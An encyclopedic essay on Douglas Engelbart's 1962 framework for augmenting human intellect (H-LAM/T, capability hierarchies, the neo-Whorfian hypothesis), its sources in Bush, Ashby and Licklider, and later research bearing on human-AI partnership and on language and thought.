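# Douglas Engelbart's augmentation of human intellect and its influence on human-computer partnership

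## Engelbart's question and the work he started from

Douglas Engelbart (1925–2013) was an American electrical engineer who spent most of his career on the question of how to make people better at understanding and solving complex problems. He gave his answer in an October 1962 report, *Augmenting Human Intellect*. He proposed treating a person and their tools, language, working methods and training as one system, and then redesigning that system. He called this augmentation. His laboratory at Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a contract research organization in Menlo Park, California, later built an interactive computer system called NLS to try out the idea. Most of his awards honored his technology, but the Doug Engelbart Institute notes that technology was not the main focus of his research.

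### How Engelbart came to the problem

Engelbart grew up during the Depression on a small farmstead near Portland, Oregon, according to a biography by the Doug Engelbart Institute. He served in the US Navy as a radar technician from 1944. In the fall of 1945, in a Red Cross library on the Philippine island of Leyte, he found a magazine article about a machine for storing and retrieving everything a person reads. Its author, Vannevar Bush, had directed American wartime research. Engelbart went home, finished his degree and took a job in California at the Ames Laboratory, part of NASA's forerunner.

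Engelbart's goal dates from December 1950, when he became engaged. Rheingold (1985), who interviewed him, recounts that Engelbart realized on the drive to work that he had now met every goal he had grown up with: an education, a steady job and a marriage. He estimated that he had about five and a half million working minutes left, and he looked for the way to use them that would help other people most. In every cause he considered, he found that problems were becoming too complex and urgent for the existing ways of handling them. By February or March of 1951, he recalled in *Interview with Douglas Engelbart*, he had committed his career to "improving mankind's capability for dealing with complexity". He got the idea for how to do this from radar, reasoning that a machine that could punch its results into cards could also draw them on a screen, and that a person could then steer through them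 with knobs and levers.

Hardly anyone was interested in Engelbart's idea. He took a doctorate at Berkeley in 1955 and taught there, but he concluded from talking with older academics that a junior professor who pursued an unpopular line of research would not last, as he explained in the Stanford Oral History Project's *Douglas Engelbart* (1987). He then helped run a small company that made computer components out of gas-discharge devices. Its backers asked SRI for an opinion, and they withdrew after SRI's engineers predicted that solid-state electronics would replace such devices. Engelbart applied to SRI in 1957 because an institute funded by contracts could ask almost anybody to pay for his idea. One of his interviewers advised him to keep the idea quiet because it would sound crazy. His first work at SRI was inventing magnetic computer components.

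These stories come from interviews given decades later, but Engelbart's *Letter to Vannevar Bush and Program On Human Effectiveness*, dated May 24, 1962, supports them in outline. It mentions "almost nothing but negative reactions" over many years. It also shows that SRI sponsored the study and that, from March 1961, the Air Force Office of Scientific Research funded half of Engelbart's time on it. The October report was the product of that Air Force contract. Engelbart told Bush that it was more than a report to a government agency, and called it "the public debut of a dream".

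### What he meant by augmentation

Engelbart defined augmenting human intellect as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem situation, understand it well enough for their needs, and derive solutions. He counted six kinds of gain. A person could understand a situation faster, understand it better, or gain a useful degree of understanding where the situation had been too complex. They could also find solutions sooner, find better solutions, or solve problems that had seemed insoluble. The book chapter version, *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (Engelbart, 1963), lists the same six gains in slightly different words.

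The definition covers the work of diplomats, executives, scientists, attorneys and designers, on problems that last twenty minutes or twenty years. It excludes "isolated clever tricks" that help only in particular situations. It does not mention computers, so a better notation or filing method could count as augmentation. It includes understanding problems as well as solving them, so a machine that produced a correct answer nobody could follow would meet only part of it.

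A definition this broad is hard to test. Engelbart gave a narrower one in the program he enclosed with his letter to Bush. Under it, a person becomes more effective by solving a problem that was previously too hard, reaching the same solution in less time, or reaching a better solution in the same time. He planned to use these criteria to measure test subjects on selected tasks.

The 1962 report opens with an imaginary architect who works at a display screen about three feet on a side, with a small keyboard and a pointer. He makes the design decisions, and the computer, his "clerk", draws, calculates, and stores and retrieves information. It shows him a steep hillside site in perspective. When he points to two spots, the distance and difference in height between them appear. He sketches an excavation, then enters a six-inch slab floor and concrete walls eight feet high, and the drawing changes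 to match. When he checks for glare, the computer calculates that one window will reflect sunlight onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. It also traces the daily movements of the building's future occupants and marks where they will get in each other's way. The architect can then store the design on tape, with the lists of considerations behind it, for a colleague, a builder or the client to explore and annotate.

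Few readers in 1962 would have seen anything like this. Most people who used a computer handed in a complete job, usually as a box of punched cards, and collected the results later, an arrangement known as batch processing. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) made fun of the delays by imagining a commander who had to direct a battle this way. The commander formulates a problem today and spends tomorrow with a programmer. Next week the computer takes 5 minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to calculate. The battle is over by the time it produces a sheet of paper 20 feet long that only hints at a tactic worth exploring.

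The equipment for something better existed, but it was expensive. By Engelbart's figures, a display cost between $20,000 and $60,000, and fast memory cost between sixty cents and $1.50 per character. A single display, whatever its size, could show only about as much text as a person can read on a surface three and a half inches square. Engelbart expected prices to fall and counted on time-sharing, in which one computer switches between many users so quickly that they seldom notice a wait.

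### The ideas he worked among

Bush's article "As We May Think" appeared in *The Atlantic Monthly* in July 1945. Bush complained that scientists were producing knowledge faster than anyone could find it again, and he put much of the blame on artificial indexing systems. He observed that human memory moves from one item to another by association, so he imagined the memex, a desk with translucent screens, a keyboard and a store of microfilm so large that someone adding 5,000 pages a day would need hundreds of years to fill it. The user could join any two items with a keystroke and build a named chain of them, which Bush called a trail. In his example, a reader wonders why the short Turkish bow apparently outdid the English longbow in the Crusades. The reader links an encyclopedia article to a passage in a history, branches off into textbooks on elasticity, and inserts a page of analysis. Years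 later, the reader can still call up the whole trail and copy it for a friend's memex.

Engelbart quoted Bush's description of the memex in full. It interested him that a person could already have done most of what the memex did with fairly ordinary photographic equipment and filing systems. But the manual steps would have taken so long that the person's memory and patience would have given out, so nobody would have worked that way. Making the steps fast and convenient made the method practical.

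Engelbart himself was not sure how much he owed to Bush. In a letter to Bush, he wrote that Bush's article had "probably influenced me quite basically". He had come across the article again about three years earlier and was startled to find how closely his own aims had followed it.

The phrase "intelligence amplifier" came from W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Engelbart cited a 1956 paper with that phrase in its title. Ashby (1956) explains the reasoning in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, starting with ordinary amplifiers. A crane driver supplies almost none of the power that lifts a load, but controls that power by moving a lever that releases it.

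Ashby argued that choices can work the same way. Suppose someone wants to keep a water bath at a set temperature, and the bath needs correcting 100 times a day for a year. Each correction is a choice between raising and lowering the temperature, which is one bit of information, so the year's corrections require 36,500 bits. If this person can make a thermostat using only 1,000 bits of choices, the thermostat then makes all the corrections, an amplification of about 36 times. Ashby went on to suggest that solving a problem is largely, perhaps entirely, selecting the right item from a set of possibilities. If intelligence is the power to select well, and a person can amplify selection as in the thermostat example, then a person can amplify intelligence too.

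The argument depends on equating intelligence with selection, though Ashby wrote only that it was "not impossible" that the two were equivalent. The thermostat also differs from Engelbart's clerk because once it works, nobody needs to attend to the bath. Ashby's amplifier could be a separate machine, and he wondered about building a regulator "of much more than human capacity" to deal with the ills of society.

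During Engelbart's study, people joked several times that he was looking for an intelligence amplifier. He rejected the term at first because he thought people could not be made more intelligent, and the only hope was to match their existing intelligence better to the problems. He changed his mind after asking where a computer system's intelligence comes from. Someone who takes the system apart level by level, from the program down to the circuits and then the transistors, never finds an intelligent component. The sophisticated behavior comes from the way simple parts work together, and Engelbart thought the same must be true of nerve cells in a brain.

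Engelbart suggested that tools and methods could help organize a person's existing abilities into something that shows more intelligence than the person could show unaided. The person's native intelligence would stay the same. He accepted the phrase "intelligence amplification" on the condition that the amplified intelligence belongs to the whole combination of person and means, which he named the H-LAM/T system. His case here rests on analogy, and he openly listed his own report among works that offered "speculations and possibilities" without significant experimental results.

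Licklider's paper of March 1960 was closer to Engelbart's subject than Bush's or Ashby's work, and Engelbart credited it with the clearest general case for using the modern computer in this way. Engelbart had settled on his goal nine years earlier, so the goal cannot have come from the paper. Licklider took the word "symbiosis" from biology, where it describes the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, which depend on each other to reproduce and feed. He hoped for an equally close partnership between people and computers, in which each would do what the other did badly.

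Part of Licklider's evidence was a record he kept of his own working hours in 1957. About 85 percent of his "thinking" time went into preparing to think, through tasks such as searching, calculating and plotting graphs. In one case he spent several hours converting the results of six experiments into comparable form, then needed only a few seconds to learn what he wanted from them. Licklider acknowledged that observing only himself was weak evidence, but it led him to propose a division of labor. People would set goals, form hypotheses, ask questions and judge results. Computers would turn hypotheses into models, test the models against data, run simulations and draw the graphs.

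Licklider distinguished this partnership from machines that merely extend a person's arm or eye, and from automation, which is meant to replace people at a task but in practice keeps them for the parts engineers could not automate. Engelbart's clerk seems to fall between an extension of the architect and a partner, because it does a great deal but sets none of the aims.

Licklider also did not expect the partnership to last forever. People would supply the goals, he wrote, "at least in the early years". He thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the human brain at most of the functions then considered its own, and he was willing to concede them "dominance in the distant future". Until then, he expected a fairly long interim in which people and computers would make the main intellectual advances together. A study group on the Air Force's research needs had estimated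 that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though Licklider added that the fifteen might be ten or five hundred. Engelbart told Bush that artificial intelligence research was perhaps the most useful guide for his own early work, but he argued that nobody needed to wait for more intelligent computers, because people could start building useful augmentation systems with the machines they had.

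People now work with kinds of software that had no name in 1962. An interactive development environment, now usually called an integrated development environment (IDE), lets a programmer write, run, inspect and repair programs in one place. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, so it can write prose or code on request. An AI assistant uses a language model to answer requests or propose work for a person to accept or reject. An AI agent is an AI assistant that plans and carries out many steps by itself, using tools, before a person looks at the result.

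## The person and the tools as one system

Engelbart credited the amplified intelligence to the H-LAM/T system, which he described in the second section of his 1962 report. The name stands for a Human using Language, Artifacts and Methodology in which he or she is Trained.

Engelbart began with someone who has normal human abilities but grew up in a culture without cars, libraries or telephones. This person has all the senses and muscles needed to drive through traffic, request a library book or call a committee meeting, and still cannot do any of these things. Other people can because their culture has given them ways to organize the small things they are able to do. Engelbart called these ways augmentation means and sorted them into four classes:

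- Artifacts are physical objects that people design for comfort, for handling materials or for handling symbols.
- Language is the way a person divides the world into concepts, together with the symbols that the person attaches to those concepts and thinks with. It includes charts, lists and diagrams as well as words.
- Methodology is the set of methods, procedures and strategies with which a person organizes work toward a goal.
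- Training is the conditioning that makes a person skilled enough at using artifacts, language and methodology for them to be of practical use.

Under these definitions, every competent adult is already "considerably augmented", as Engelbart put it. He was therefore proposing to redesign an existing system that had developed gradually, with little deliberate planning.

### Capabilities made of smaller capabilities

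Engelbart thought that the mind learns and acts only in small steps, and that the means of augmentation let a person work through a large problem by breaking it into steps of that size. Every process consists of smaller processes. Writing a letter of the alphabet takes several pencil strokes, and each stroke takes several muscle movements. Writing prose is one part of organizing a committee or changing a policy. People approach a new task by drawing on a repertoire of things they can already do, much as a mechanic draws on a tool kit, and they reuse the same ones in many different tasks rather than inventing a completely new process each time. Engelbart called this arrangement a hierarchy of capabilities.

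Engelbart doubted that anyone could find the absolute bottom of the hierarchy, so he used a practical one, treating a capability as basic if the people redesigning the system cannot usefully change it. How far a finger can extend is basic, but the speed and coordination of its movement are not, because practice improves them. The bottom therefore depends on what a project allows. He noted that one project might rule out long retraining or undignified behavior, while another might accept years of training, very expensive equipment or special drugs.

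The hierarchy contains three kinds of process. An explicit-human process happens entirely within the person, an explicit-artifact process happens in a tool without human intervention, and a composite process combines the two. Engelbart believed that almost everything a professional does in a day's work is composite, because it involves writing, sketching or rearranging something outside the head.

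His main example was an important memo. He listed five steps and classified them differently for a short memo and a complicated one:

| Step | Memo of about a paragraph | Complicated memo |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Human | Composite |
| Developing the subject matter | Human | Composite |
| Composing the text | Human | Composite |
| Producing the paper copy | Composite | Composite |
| Distributing it | Composite | Composite |

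Someone writing a short memo can plan and compose it mentally. Someone writing a complicated memo needs at least a pencil and paper to plan it, and may go through several drafts and revised plans. So the classification of a step depends on how someone does it as well as on what it is.

None of the five steps takes place wholly in an artifact. The artifact processes appear one level below them. When the writer types the memo, the finger movement is a human process, and the movement of the typewriter's linkage after the finger presses the key is an artifact process.

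Writing the memo also uses language and methodology. The word "memorandum" names a concept, a formal package of information sent to a set of people for a certain kind of consideration. The order in which the writer takes the steps is part of the methodology. Engelbart then added one more capability, the executive capability, which is the ability to call on the others in the right sequence and at the right time. He called it the seventh, although he had listed only five, and the error remained in the 1963 version.

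### How one change spreads

Engelbart used an imaginary writing machine to show why he wanted to study the whole hierarchy. The machine is a fast electric typewriter that prints each character in a special shape, with invisible components in the ink, so that a stylus on a wire can recognize it. When the writer runs the stylus along a line of old text, the machine types the same words into the new draft. A small memory lets the writer move the stylus much faster than the machine can type. Copying and pasting in a word processor now does the same job.

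The machine directly changes only one fairly low-level capability, composing and modifying text, but that change affects capabilities higher in the hierarchy. A writer who can assemble a new draft from pieces of old ones can write the first draft in any order and sort it out later, which makes it practical to follow more complicated lines of thought. If records are easy to update, the writer can also keep special files that current work both uses and adds to, and these files make still more complex procedures manageable.

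Change can also travel down, since a new high-level capability may give someone a reason to use a low-level ability that was always available but had no purpose. In a 1986 talk published with Irby's *Doug Engelbart Introduction*, Engelbart used an office example to show how needs move down an organization and possibilities move up. Someone with an idea for a better way of working may need the mail room to make one more delivery a day. Once it does, other people see new uses for the extra delivery, and one of those uses may require a change at the copy center.

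Engelbart expected the market to make such changes slowly. Manufacturers would sell slightly better equipment, people would gradually adjust their habits, and only then would there be customers for anything more radical. He thought a research group could move much faster by exploring changes to equipment, language and methods together.

### The two domains

In Engelbart's account, the person and the artifacts are the only physical components of the system, so every composite process ultimately breaks down into processes in the person and processes in the artifacts. He called these two areas of activity domains and drew them in the report's first figure. The figure's labels are human processes, artifact processes, matching processes, the man-artifact interface and the outside world.

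Typing shows how the parts fit together. Choosing a word is a process deep in the human domain. Finger movements pass that choice to the typewriter's key linkage, which activates a deeper artifact process that puts ink on the paper. The finger movements and the key linkage are both matching processes, and the interface lies where they connect. Engineers already spoke of a "man-machine interface" when the artifact was a complex machine, but Engelbart pointed out that people had been working across such a boundary for centuries, ever since they began using tools. A better keyboard improves the matching processes, but it doesn't directly improve the choice of words or what the machine can do with them.

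This figure is the source for the claim that a person who works with a computer has a biological part and a digital part, but it supports that claim only loosely. The artifact domain includes all artifacts, even pencils and paper, so it is digital only to the extent that the tools are. Engelbart also described the two domains as parts of the H-LAM/T system. He did not say that the artifacts are part of the person. That idea is closer to the later philosophical claim of the extended mind.

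The larger problem is that language and methodology are not physical components, so neither has its own domain in the drawing. They exist in what the person has learned and in the marks and procedures that people share. Counting only the body and the computer leaves out three of the four augmentation means.

### Directing and doing

Engelbart divided the smaller capabilities that make up any larger one into two classes. Executive capabilities are used to understand the situation, plan the work and see it through, while direct-contributive capabilities do the work itself. When a telephone rings, picking up the receiver and saying hello are direct work. Recognizing what the ringing means, deciding to pick up the receiver and waiting until that is done before starting to say hello are executive work.

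The executive part grows as tasks become more complex. A person writes a word with a pencil automatically once a higher-level process calls for it. Telephoning someone takes conscious attention, because the caller has to see the need for the call, look up the number and dial it. For more complex tasks, unaided memory is not enough, so a person writes a list of steps and checks them off. For the most complex tasks, a person may need months to understand the situation before planning can begin.

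These tasks are also nested. The phone call may be part of arranging a committee meeting, which is part of setting a budget policy, which is part of estimating how many staff an organization needs. At every level the same person must track progress, reconsider the goal and maintain the records. Engelbart listed the roles this person fills, from policy maker and goal setter to clerk and janitor, and observed that hardly anyone is trained in more than a few of them.

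To show the overhead in a hierarchy of capabilities, Engelbart compared it to a network of contractors. Each capability is an independent contractor who plans a job, writes specifications, hires subcontractors and supervises them. Each subcontractor does the same, down to the people who do the production work. If these workers could know what to do and when, all the contractors above them could disappear and nobody would notice. Since they cannot know, the contractors are necessary, but they are still a burden.

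Engelbart then brought the comparison closer to a single person's situation. He supposed that the contractors and workers all do the same kind of work, understanding and solving problems, and that the total supply of talent is fixed. He also supposed that one individual does the thinking for every contractor, switching attention from one to the next. Time this person spends directing then reduces the time left for direct work. Engelbart gave no figures, but someone might, for example, spend four hours of a ten-hour day directing and six on direct work. A tool that halves the directing time, without doing any of the direct work, frees two hours and so increases the time for direct work by a third.

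The burden is heaviest when the problem is unclear. People usually solve hard problems by trial and error, changing their plans as they learn more. In the contractor network, each change requires new specifications, plans and records at many levels. Engelbart thought the freedom to change course was extremely important, but paper made it laborious, so people settled for plans they could not easily revise. He hoped that computers would give people "the freedom and power of disorderly processes". He added that for a complex task, working out what to do may be harder than doing it. In his 1963 version, Engelbart proposed that the computer help directly with the plans, lists and records of the executive role at all the higher levels, whereas existing artifacts helped only with lower-order capabilities.

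In *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, Tong (2026) reads Licklider's computer as a colleague, but Engelbart's system as an environment that a person inhabits and controls. The executive role supports this reading, because Engelbart gave every supervisory job to the human. But in the contractor comparison, supervising also uses up the person's limited attention, so a tool could take over some of the supervising, as an AI agent does when it acts like a subcontractor and plans its own steps.

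### Intelligence as organization

Engelbart found no intelligent component inside a computer, so he concluded that if intelligence depends on any one thing, it is organization. He said its most likely source was "synergism," a term he borrowed from biology for cases in which agents working together have a greater effect than the sum of their separate effects.

Engelbart thought that culture had added levels of organization on top of those that evolution had built into the brain. In this sense, he wrote, people had been developing "artificial intelligence" for centuries.

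Engelbart attributed the amplified intelligence to the whole system of person and tools, but he assumed that the key decision in solving a complex problem would come from the person's own understanding. In his view, nearly everything the system did before that decision served to build that understanding.

Failing to find an intelligent component shows that organization matters, but not that the quality of the components matters little. Engelbart partly conceded this when he wrote that basic powers such as memory and pattern perception affect processes at many levels of the hierarchy at once, so differences in them have a compounded effect on the result. Yet he had said in his introduction that a person's effectiveness was then unlikely to be "intelligence limited". Both statements could be true if existing tools and methods waste most of people's ability, but he did not measure how much they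 waste. Researchers could look into this by giving the same improved tools and training to people of differing ability. If the most able people gained far more than everyone else, native ability would be a tighter limit than Engelbart supposed.

### What would count against the model

Part of the model cannot be wrong, because any piece of work happens in a person, in a tool, or in both, and the three kinds of process cover all these cases. Engelbart himself wrote in 1963 that readers should treat the framework as tentative, and not as "a detailed prediction or a collection of factual statements". He also admitted to feeling "rather unscholarly" about citing so little supporting work.

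The claim about amplified intelligence is easier to test, but the result depends on the comparison. Engelbart's standard was that the system should show more intelligence than an unaided human could, which is true of almost any useful tool. A stricter standard is that the person and the tool together should do better than either one alone. This distinction hardly mattered in 1962, when the tools could not do the work by themselves, but it matters now that AI can do some tasks alone. Tong's review reports that people working with AI tend to do worse than the AI alone on judgment and decision tasks, though the combination tends to bring gains in creating content and formulating problems. A team that does better than the unaided person but worse than the machine meets Engelbart's standard and fails the stricter one. The dictionary definition of synergism sets a third standard, that the joint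 effect should exceed the sum of the separate effects, but it is hard to say what it would mean to add two amounts of understanding.

Engelbart also claimed that a change in one capability spreads to others. If people who received a much better tool kept doing the same work in the same way, only faster, that would count against his claim. Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues (2026) provide some recent evidence in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*. In August 2026 they asked software developers at Microsoft whether AI let them do anything at work that they could not do before, and analyzed 331 of the answers. In 45 percent, developers described familiar work they could now do faster. In 36.9 percent, they described work that had been out of reach or impractical. In another 12.4 percent, they described new kinds of work that came with AI, such as setting standards for its output and directing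 AI agents. The remaining answers named no specific task.

About half of the answers describe a change in what people do, as Engelbart would have expected. Nearly as many mention only speed, even though the question asked about new abilities. "I could do everything I currently do without AI," one developer wrote. The evidence is weak. Only 8.9 percent of the 4,000 developers who received the survey responded, and Choudhuri and colleagues caution that people can misjudge even whether they sped up or slowed down. Engelbart's model could also fit almost any split between the two kinds of answer, because he never said how far a change should spread or how long it should take.

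Engelbart formally hypothesized that an engineering-like approach to redesigning the changeable parts of the system can significantly improve a person's intellectual effectiveness. A fair test would compare people who receive only a new tool with people who receive the same tool along with new methods, terms and training to match. If both groups improved equally, there would be little reason to treat the four augmentation means as one system. Engelbart did not propose this comparison for his first research group. He expected any real gains to be obvious without careful measurement. If none appeared after a year or so, he recommended "incorporating more science" into the approach rather than giving up the hypothesis.

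Engelbart drew one specific forecast from the framework. A computer can rearrange stored information into whatever view a person needs, but only if it can read all of that information. He therefore conjectured that reference material would be much more valuable in computer-readable form, and that systems that stored pages as tiny photographs, like the microfilm in Bush's memex, would be worth considerably less than most people presumed. He was right, but he also expected computer memory to become cheaper, and that expectation alone might have led someone to the same forecast without any theory of augmentation.

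The model seems most useful as a guide to where a designer should look for improvements, which is roughly how Engelbart defended it. In the 1986 talk published with Irby's introduction, he acknowledged that his framework documents appeared "unusably general and vague" to many people, but in his own judgment almost everything distinctive about his laboratory's products came from them.

### The 1988 version

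Engelbart later redrew the model as a human system and a tool system, which together form what he now called the augmentation system. *The Augmentation System Framework* (Engelbart and Hooper, 1988) presents this version, combining Kristina Hooper's commentary with Engelbart's remarks from conversations in 1986 and 1987 and a talk in October 1987.

These differ from the two domains of 1962 because they separate tools from everything else that a culture provides, rather than the person's body from the artifacts. The Doug Engelbart Institute defines the human system as the intangibles that people use, including methods, conventions, language, paradigms, values and skills. Language and methodology, which had no domain of their own in the 1962 drawing, now have a place equal to that of the machines. Most of the human system is therefore learned from other people rather than biological. Hooper's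 text also includes a person's basic abilities in the human system, but the figures label those abilities separately, and the Institute's definition leaves them out.

In the new figures, a capability such as programming a computer or writing an understandable document draws on both systems, and the person needs skill and knowledge to use either one. The hierarchy remains, and each new capability interacts with existing ones.

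In 1962 Engelbart wrote mostly about redesigning the system, though he allowed for what he called a guided evolutionary process. By 1988, he and Hooper wrote that "evolution is the only viable strategy", because an entire augmentation system is too complex for anyone to design. In this view, tools develop together with the language, methods and organizations of the people who use them, which Engelbart called co-evolution. He expected the computer to put unusual strain on this process. He had learned from studying how physical devices behave at different sizes that a large enough change in quantity brings a change in kind; an airplane, for example, may not fly if it is built to a different scale.

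Engelbart thought the two systems had not kept pace with each other. In the 1986 talk, he complained that the evolution of the user's side had been "badly neglected".

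## How tools for handling symbols change thinking

Engelbart expected a new tool to change its users' language and ways of thinking as well as how fast they work. In his 1962 report, he explained this in terms of symbols, meaning the words, numerals, diagrams and other marks that stand for concepts.

### Four stages

Engelbart described the growth of human intellect as a progression through four stages:

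1. Handling concepts without symbols. A person lets a door swing shut, suddenly pictures someone following with hot coffee and sticky pastries, and reaches back to stop the door. Engelbart thought people could hunt, build primitive shelters and play practical jokes with this kind of thinking alone.
2. Handling symbols in the head. A shepherd with twenty-seven sheep can remember one number and occasionally count, instead of remembering what each sheep looks like.
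3. Handling symbols by hand outside the head. A stick and some sand, or a pencil and paper, supplement a person's memory and ability to visualize.
4. Automated external symbol manipulation. A computer arranges, moves, stores and recalls symbols in front of the person and transforms them by complicated rules, in response to very little input.

Engelbart left out what speech and writing do for cooperation because he wanted to know what symbols do for one person thinking alone. He did not try to predict the concepts of the fourth stage, noting that someone who had never drawn or written anything could not have predicted the bar graph, long division or the card file. He offered no historical evidence for the sequence of stages, so it is more useful for classifying tools than for describing prehistory.

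### The neo-Whorfian hypothesis

The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf and the writer Alfred Korzybski had argued that language affects thinking considerably. In their view, people whose language has no words for a concept find it hard to express and are less likely to learn much about it. Engelbart quoted the strong form of this argument, that the structure of a culture's language limits its view of the world.

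Engelbart mentioned the objection that people who often need a concept will find an easier way to express it. He replied that a language also influences its own development, because speakers fit new matters into the forms they already have. He reasoned that English must have changed much less than daily life since Shakespeare, because people can still read him, and that it was therefore unlikely to be the best possible language for solving modern problems. This argument is weak. English has kept enough old words for people to read Shakespeare, but that does not show that it lacks the new words it needs.

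He then offered his own version of the idea and named it the neo-Whorfian hypothesis. In this version, the ways people have of handling symbols outside the head directly affect how a culture's language develops and how well its members can do intellectual work. Whorf's claim starts from language, while Engelbart's starts from tools such as the pencil, the card file or the computer. If both are right, a tool influences thinking directly and through the language that develops around it. Engelbart's claim is milder, because a tool can affect thought without limiting it. It is also more useful to a laboratory, because engineers can change a writing tool far more easily than they can change English.

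### A pencil tied to a brick

Engelbart wanted a simple way to see what the hypothesis implied. He found it easier to make a writing tool worse than to imagine a better one, so he supposed that brains as powerful as ours had evolved in a world where the neatest possible pencil was as hard to handle as a brick. He then fastened a pencil to a brick and compared ways of writing the sentence "Augmentation is fundamentally a matter of organization."

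The sentence took 7 seconds on a typewriter, 20 seconds in ordinary handwriting and 65 seconds with the brick. Writing larger with the brick cut the time to 42 seconds, but the writer needed a separate sheet to finish. The brick also made the writing less precise, and writing the passage twice tired the hand and arm.

Engelbart inferred that a civilization whose only pencils were as unwieldy as bricks would have kept different records, and so would have organized its commerce and government differently. The effort of calculating and writing out long arguments would have discouraged people from experimenting with new concepts. Their symbols would probably have required less movement to write.

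The demonstration shows that a clumsy tool makes writing slower and more tiring, but not that it changes thinking, because nobody solved a problem or developed an idea with the brick. Engelbart did not report how many people wrote or how many times. His inference about civilization comes from the thought experiment, and he said only that it gave "a little intuitive substantiation" to his hypothesis.

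The times also raise a difficulty Engelbart did not discuss. The typewriter was almost three times as fast as the pencil, which was a little over three times as fast as a pencil tied to a brick. If a factor of three in writing speed could have changed the course of civilization, the typewriter should have noticeably changed the thinking of people who took it up, and he offered no evidence that it did. He might have answered that speed is not all that matters, since a typewriter is little help in drawing a diagram or rearranging a draft.

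The brick was a more successful way to explain the idea. Ted Nelson, a writer on computing, called it "a beautiful example" in a 1974 book quoted on the web page *Doug Engelbart*.

Engelbart also imagined a better tool, a cheap pocket device that could display a one-paragraph definition from an unabridged dictionary in less than three seconds, as phones now can. He asked how such a device would affect people's vocabulary, their schools and their willingness to explore unfamiliar fields, but he left the questions open.

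### Five kinds of structure

Engelbart distinguished five kinds of structuring, or purposeful organization, to describe how a tool for writing can affect understanding. He called the list tentative.

| Kind | What a person organizes | Augmentation means |
|---|---|---|
| Mental | Images, associations and concepts in the mind, conscious or not | None; it belongs to the person |
| Concept | Ideas built from other ideas | Language |
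| Symbol | Words, charts, lists, diagrams and tables | Language |
| Process | Actions, and the planning and supervising of actions | Methodology, "plus a little more" |
| Physical | The construction of the tools themselves | Artifacts |

Mental structure gives a person understanding and judgment. Engelbart did not know whether it grows like a garden, comes together through practice like a basketball team, or is assembled piece by piece like a machine. He thought research could proceed without an answer, because teachers knew from experience that some ways of presenting ideas lead to understanding. He called concepts the "medium of exchange" between the outside world and the mind, and a symbol represents a concept so that the mind can work with it.

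The same concepts can take many symbolic forms, and some forms are much easier to work with than others. Arabic numerals are usually better than Roman ones for a large set of figures, and a graph is often better than a table. The best form also changes from moment to moment with a person's needs, so Engelbart cared about how quickly one form could become another.

Paper is poor at showing the same material in different ways, because what the reader sees is also what the paper stores. Engelbart realized that a computer can separate the two. It can store one structure, with many relationships explicitly labeled, and build whatever view a person requests. One view might gather every statement that bears on a single consideration in an argument. Another might replace specialists' words with the reader's own definitions. If the reader edits a view, the computer changes the stored structure to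 match and can catch some inconsistencies. The stored form might be nearly incomprehensible to a person, but nobody would need to read it directly. Engelbart's laboratory later built structured text and views of this kind into NLS.

The kinds of structuring also depend on each other in a circle. Suppose someone studying a long argument about a new hospital asks the computer for every statement about cost. With the statements side by side, the reader notices that some refer to the price of the building and others to the expense of running it. Separating and naming these two concepts changes how the reader understands the disagreement. That understanding suggests labeling each statement by the kind of cost it concerns and comparing the two groups, which would have made no sense before. The computer makes the extra sorting and relabeling practical, and the results may reveal another distinction.

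Engelbart called this interaction regenerative. He thought most people who considered using computers this way saw only the "one-pass" improvement, the time a better tool saves on existing work. He expected a much larger gain from new concepts and methods that would become manageable only after the earlier improvements. He did not explain why later rounds of improvement should bring as much as the first.

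### Later research on language and thought

Whorf's half of the argument is easier to study than Engelbart's, and number words are a good case because researchers can check whether an answer is exactly right. Pirahã, a language of the Brazilian Amazon, has words for roughly one, roughly two and many. An early study concluded that its speakers did not represent exact quantities above three. *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language* (da Silva Sinha, Kamaiura Sabino and colleagues, 2026) recounts that later researchers questioned this conclusion because the results may depend on how an experimenter sets up the test.

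According to *Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition*, Pirahã speakers succeeded at several tasks that required exact numbers, but had trouble with larger sets and with tasks that relied on memory. Indigenous Australian children whose languages lack words for high exact numbers did as well as English-speaking children from Melbourne, partly by using spatial strategies. Number words therefore seem helpful but not necessary for handling exact quantities.

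da Silva Sinha and colleagues tested 12 speakers of Awetý, an Amazonian language with exactly twenty number words, and 12 speakers of Brazilian Portuguese. The participants used wooden blocks to reproduce quantities from 1 to 20, which they had seen as blocks or heard as knocks. The two groups performed about equally well on this and the other nonverbal tasks. The groups were small, and because Awetý has a word for every quantity in the range, the study cannot show what people do without the words. It does mention one case that would have interested Engelbart. The researchers found no evidence that Awetý speakers count intervals of time in words, but there is a record of people using a knotted string to estimate the length of a fishing trip.

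These results fit a mild version of Whorf's claim, that words are useful tools for thinking, but count against the stronger claim that language sets the limits of thought.

### Experiments on information outside the head

Engelbart's own hypothesis is about external symbols, and psychologists have studied these mostly in short laboratory tasks. A common assumption is that paper and screens help by extending memory. Zhang and Wang (2009), in *An Exploration of the Relations between External Representations and Working Memory*, put this to the test. In their first experiment, 24 undergraduates memorized two columns of digits, with two digits per column for half of the students and three for the other half. A second screen then showed two columns of digits, one column of digits and one of X's, or only X's. The students compared the columns row by row and pressed a key to show which digit was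 larger, using their memory for any column that the X's had replaced. They made errors in these shares of the trials:

| Where the digits were | Two per column | Three per column |
|---|---|---|
| Both columns on the screen | 0.52% | 3.1% |
| One on the screen, one in memory | 5.2% | 8.9% |
| Both in memory | 5.7% | 4.2% |

Students made fewer errors when they could see both columns of digits. Seeing only one column did not reliably reduce errors compared with seeing neither, although it did make students faster when each column had three digits. Zhang and Wang attributed the benefit of visible digits to quicker retrieval rather than to the limited capacity of memory. Students who compared two remembered columns had to search back and forth through a memorized list. After two further experiments that changed the order in which students memorized the digits, the researchers concluded that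 visible information can make a task harder when it does not match well with what a person remembers.

This supports Engelbart's emphasis on finding the right form for the need of the moment. It also means that moving more of a task onto a screen doesn't always help. Similarly, *Does Physical Interaction with Insight Problems Really Affect the Solution Rate?* reported in May 2026 that handling physical objects did not necessarily help people solve puzzles, while just seeing a picture of the objects sometimes did.

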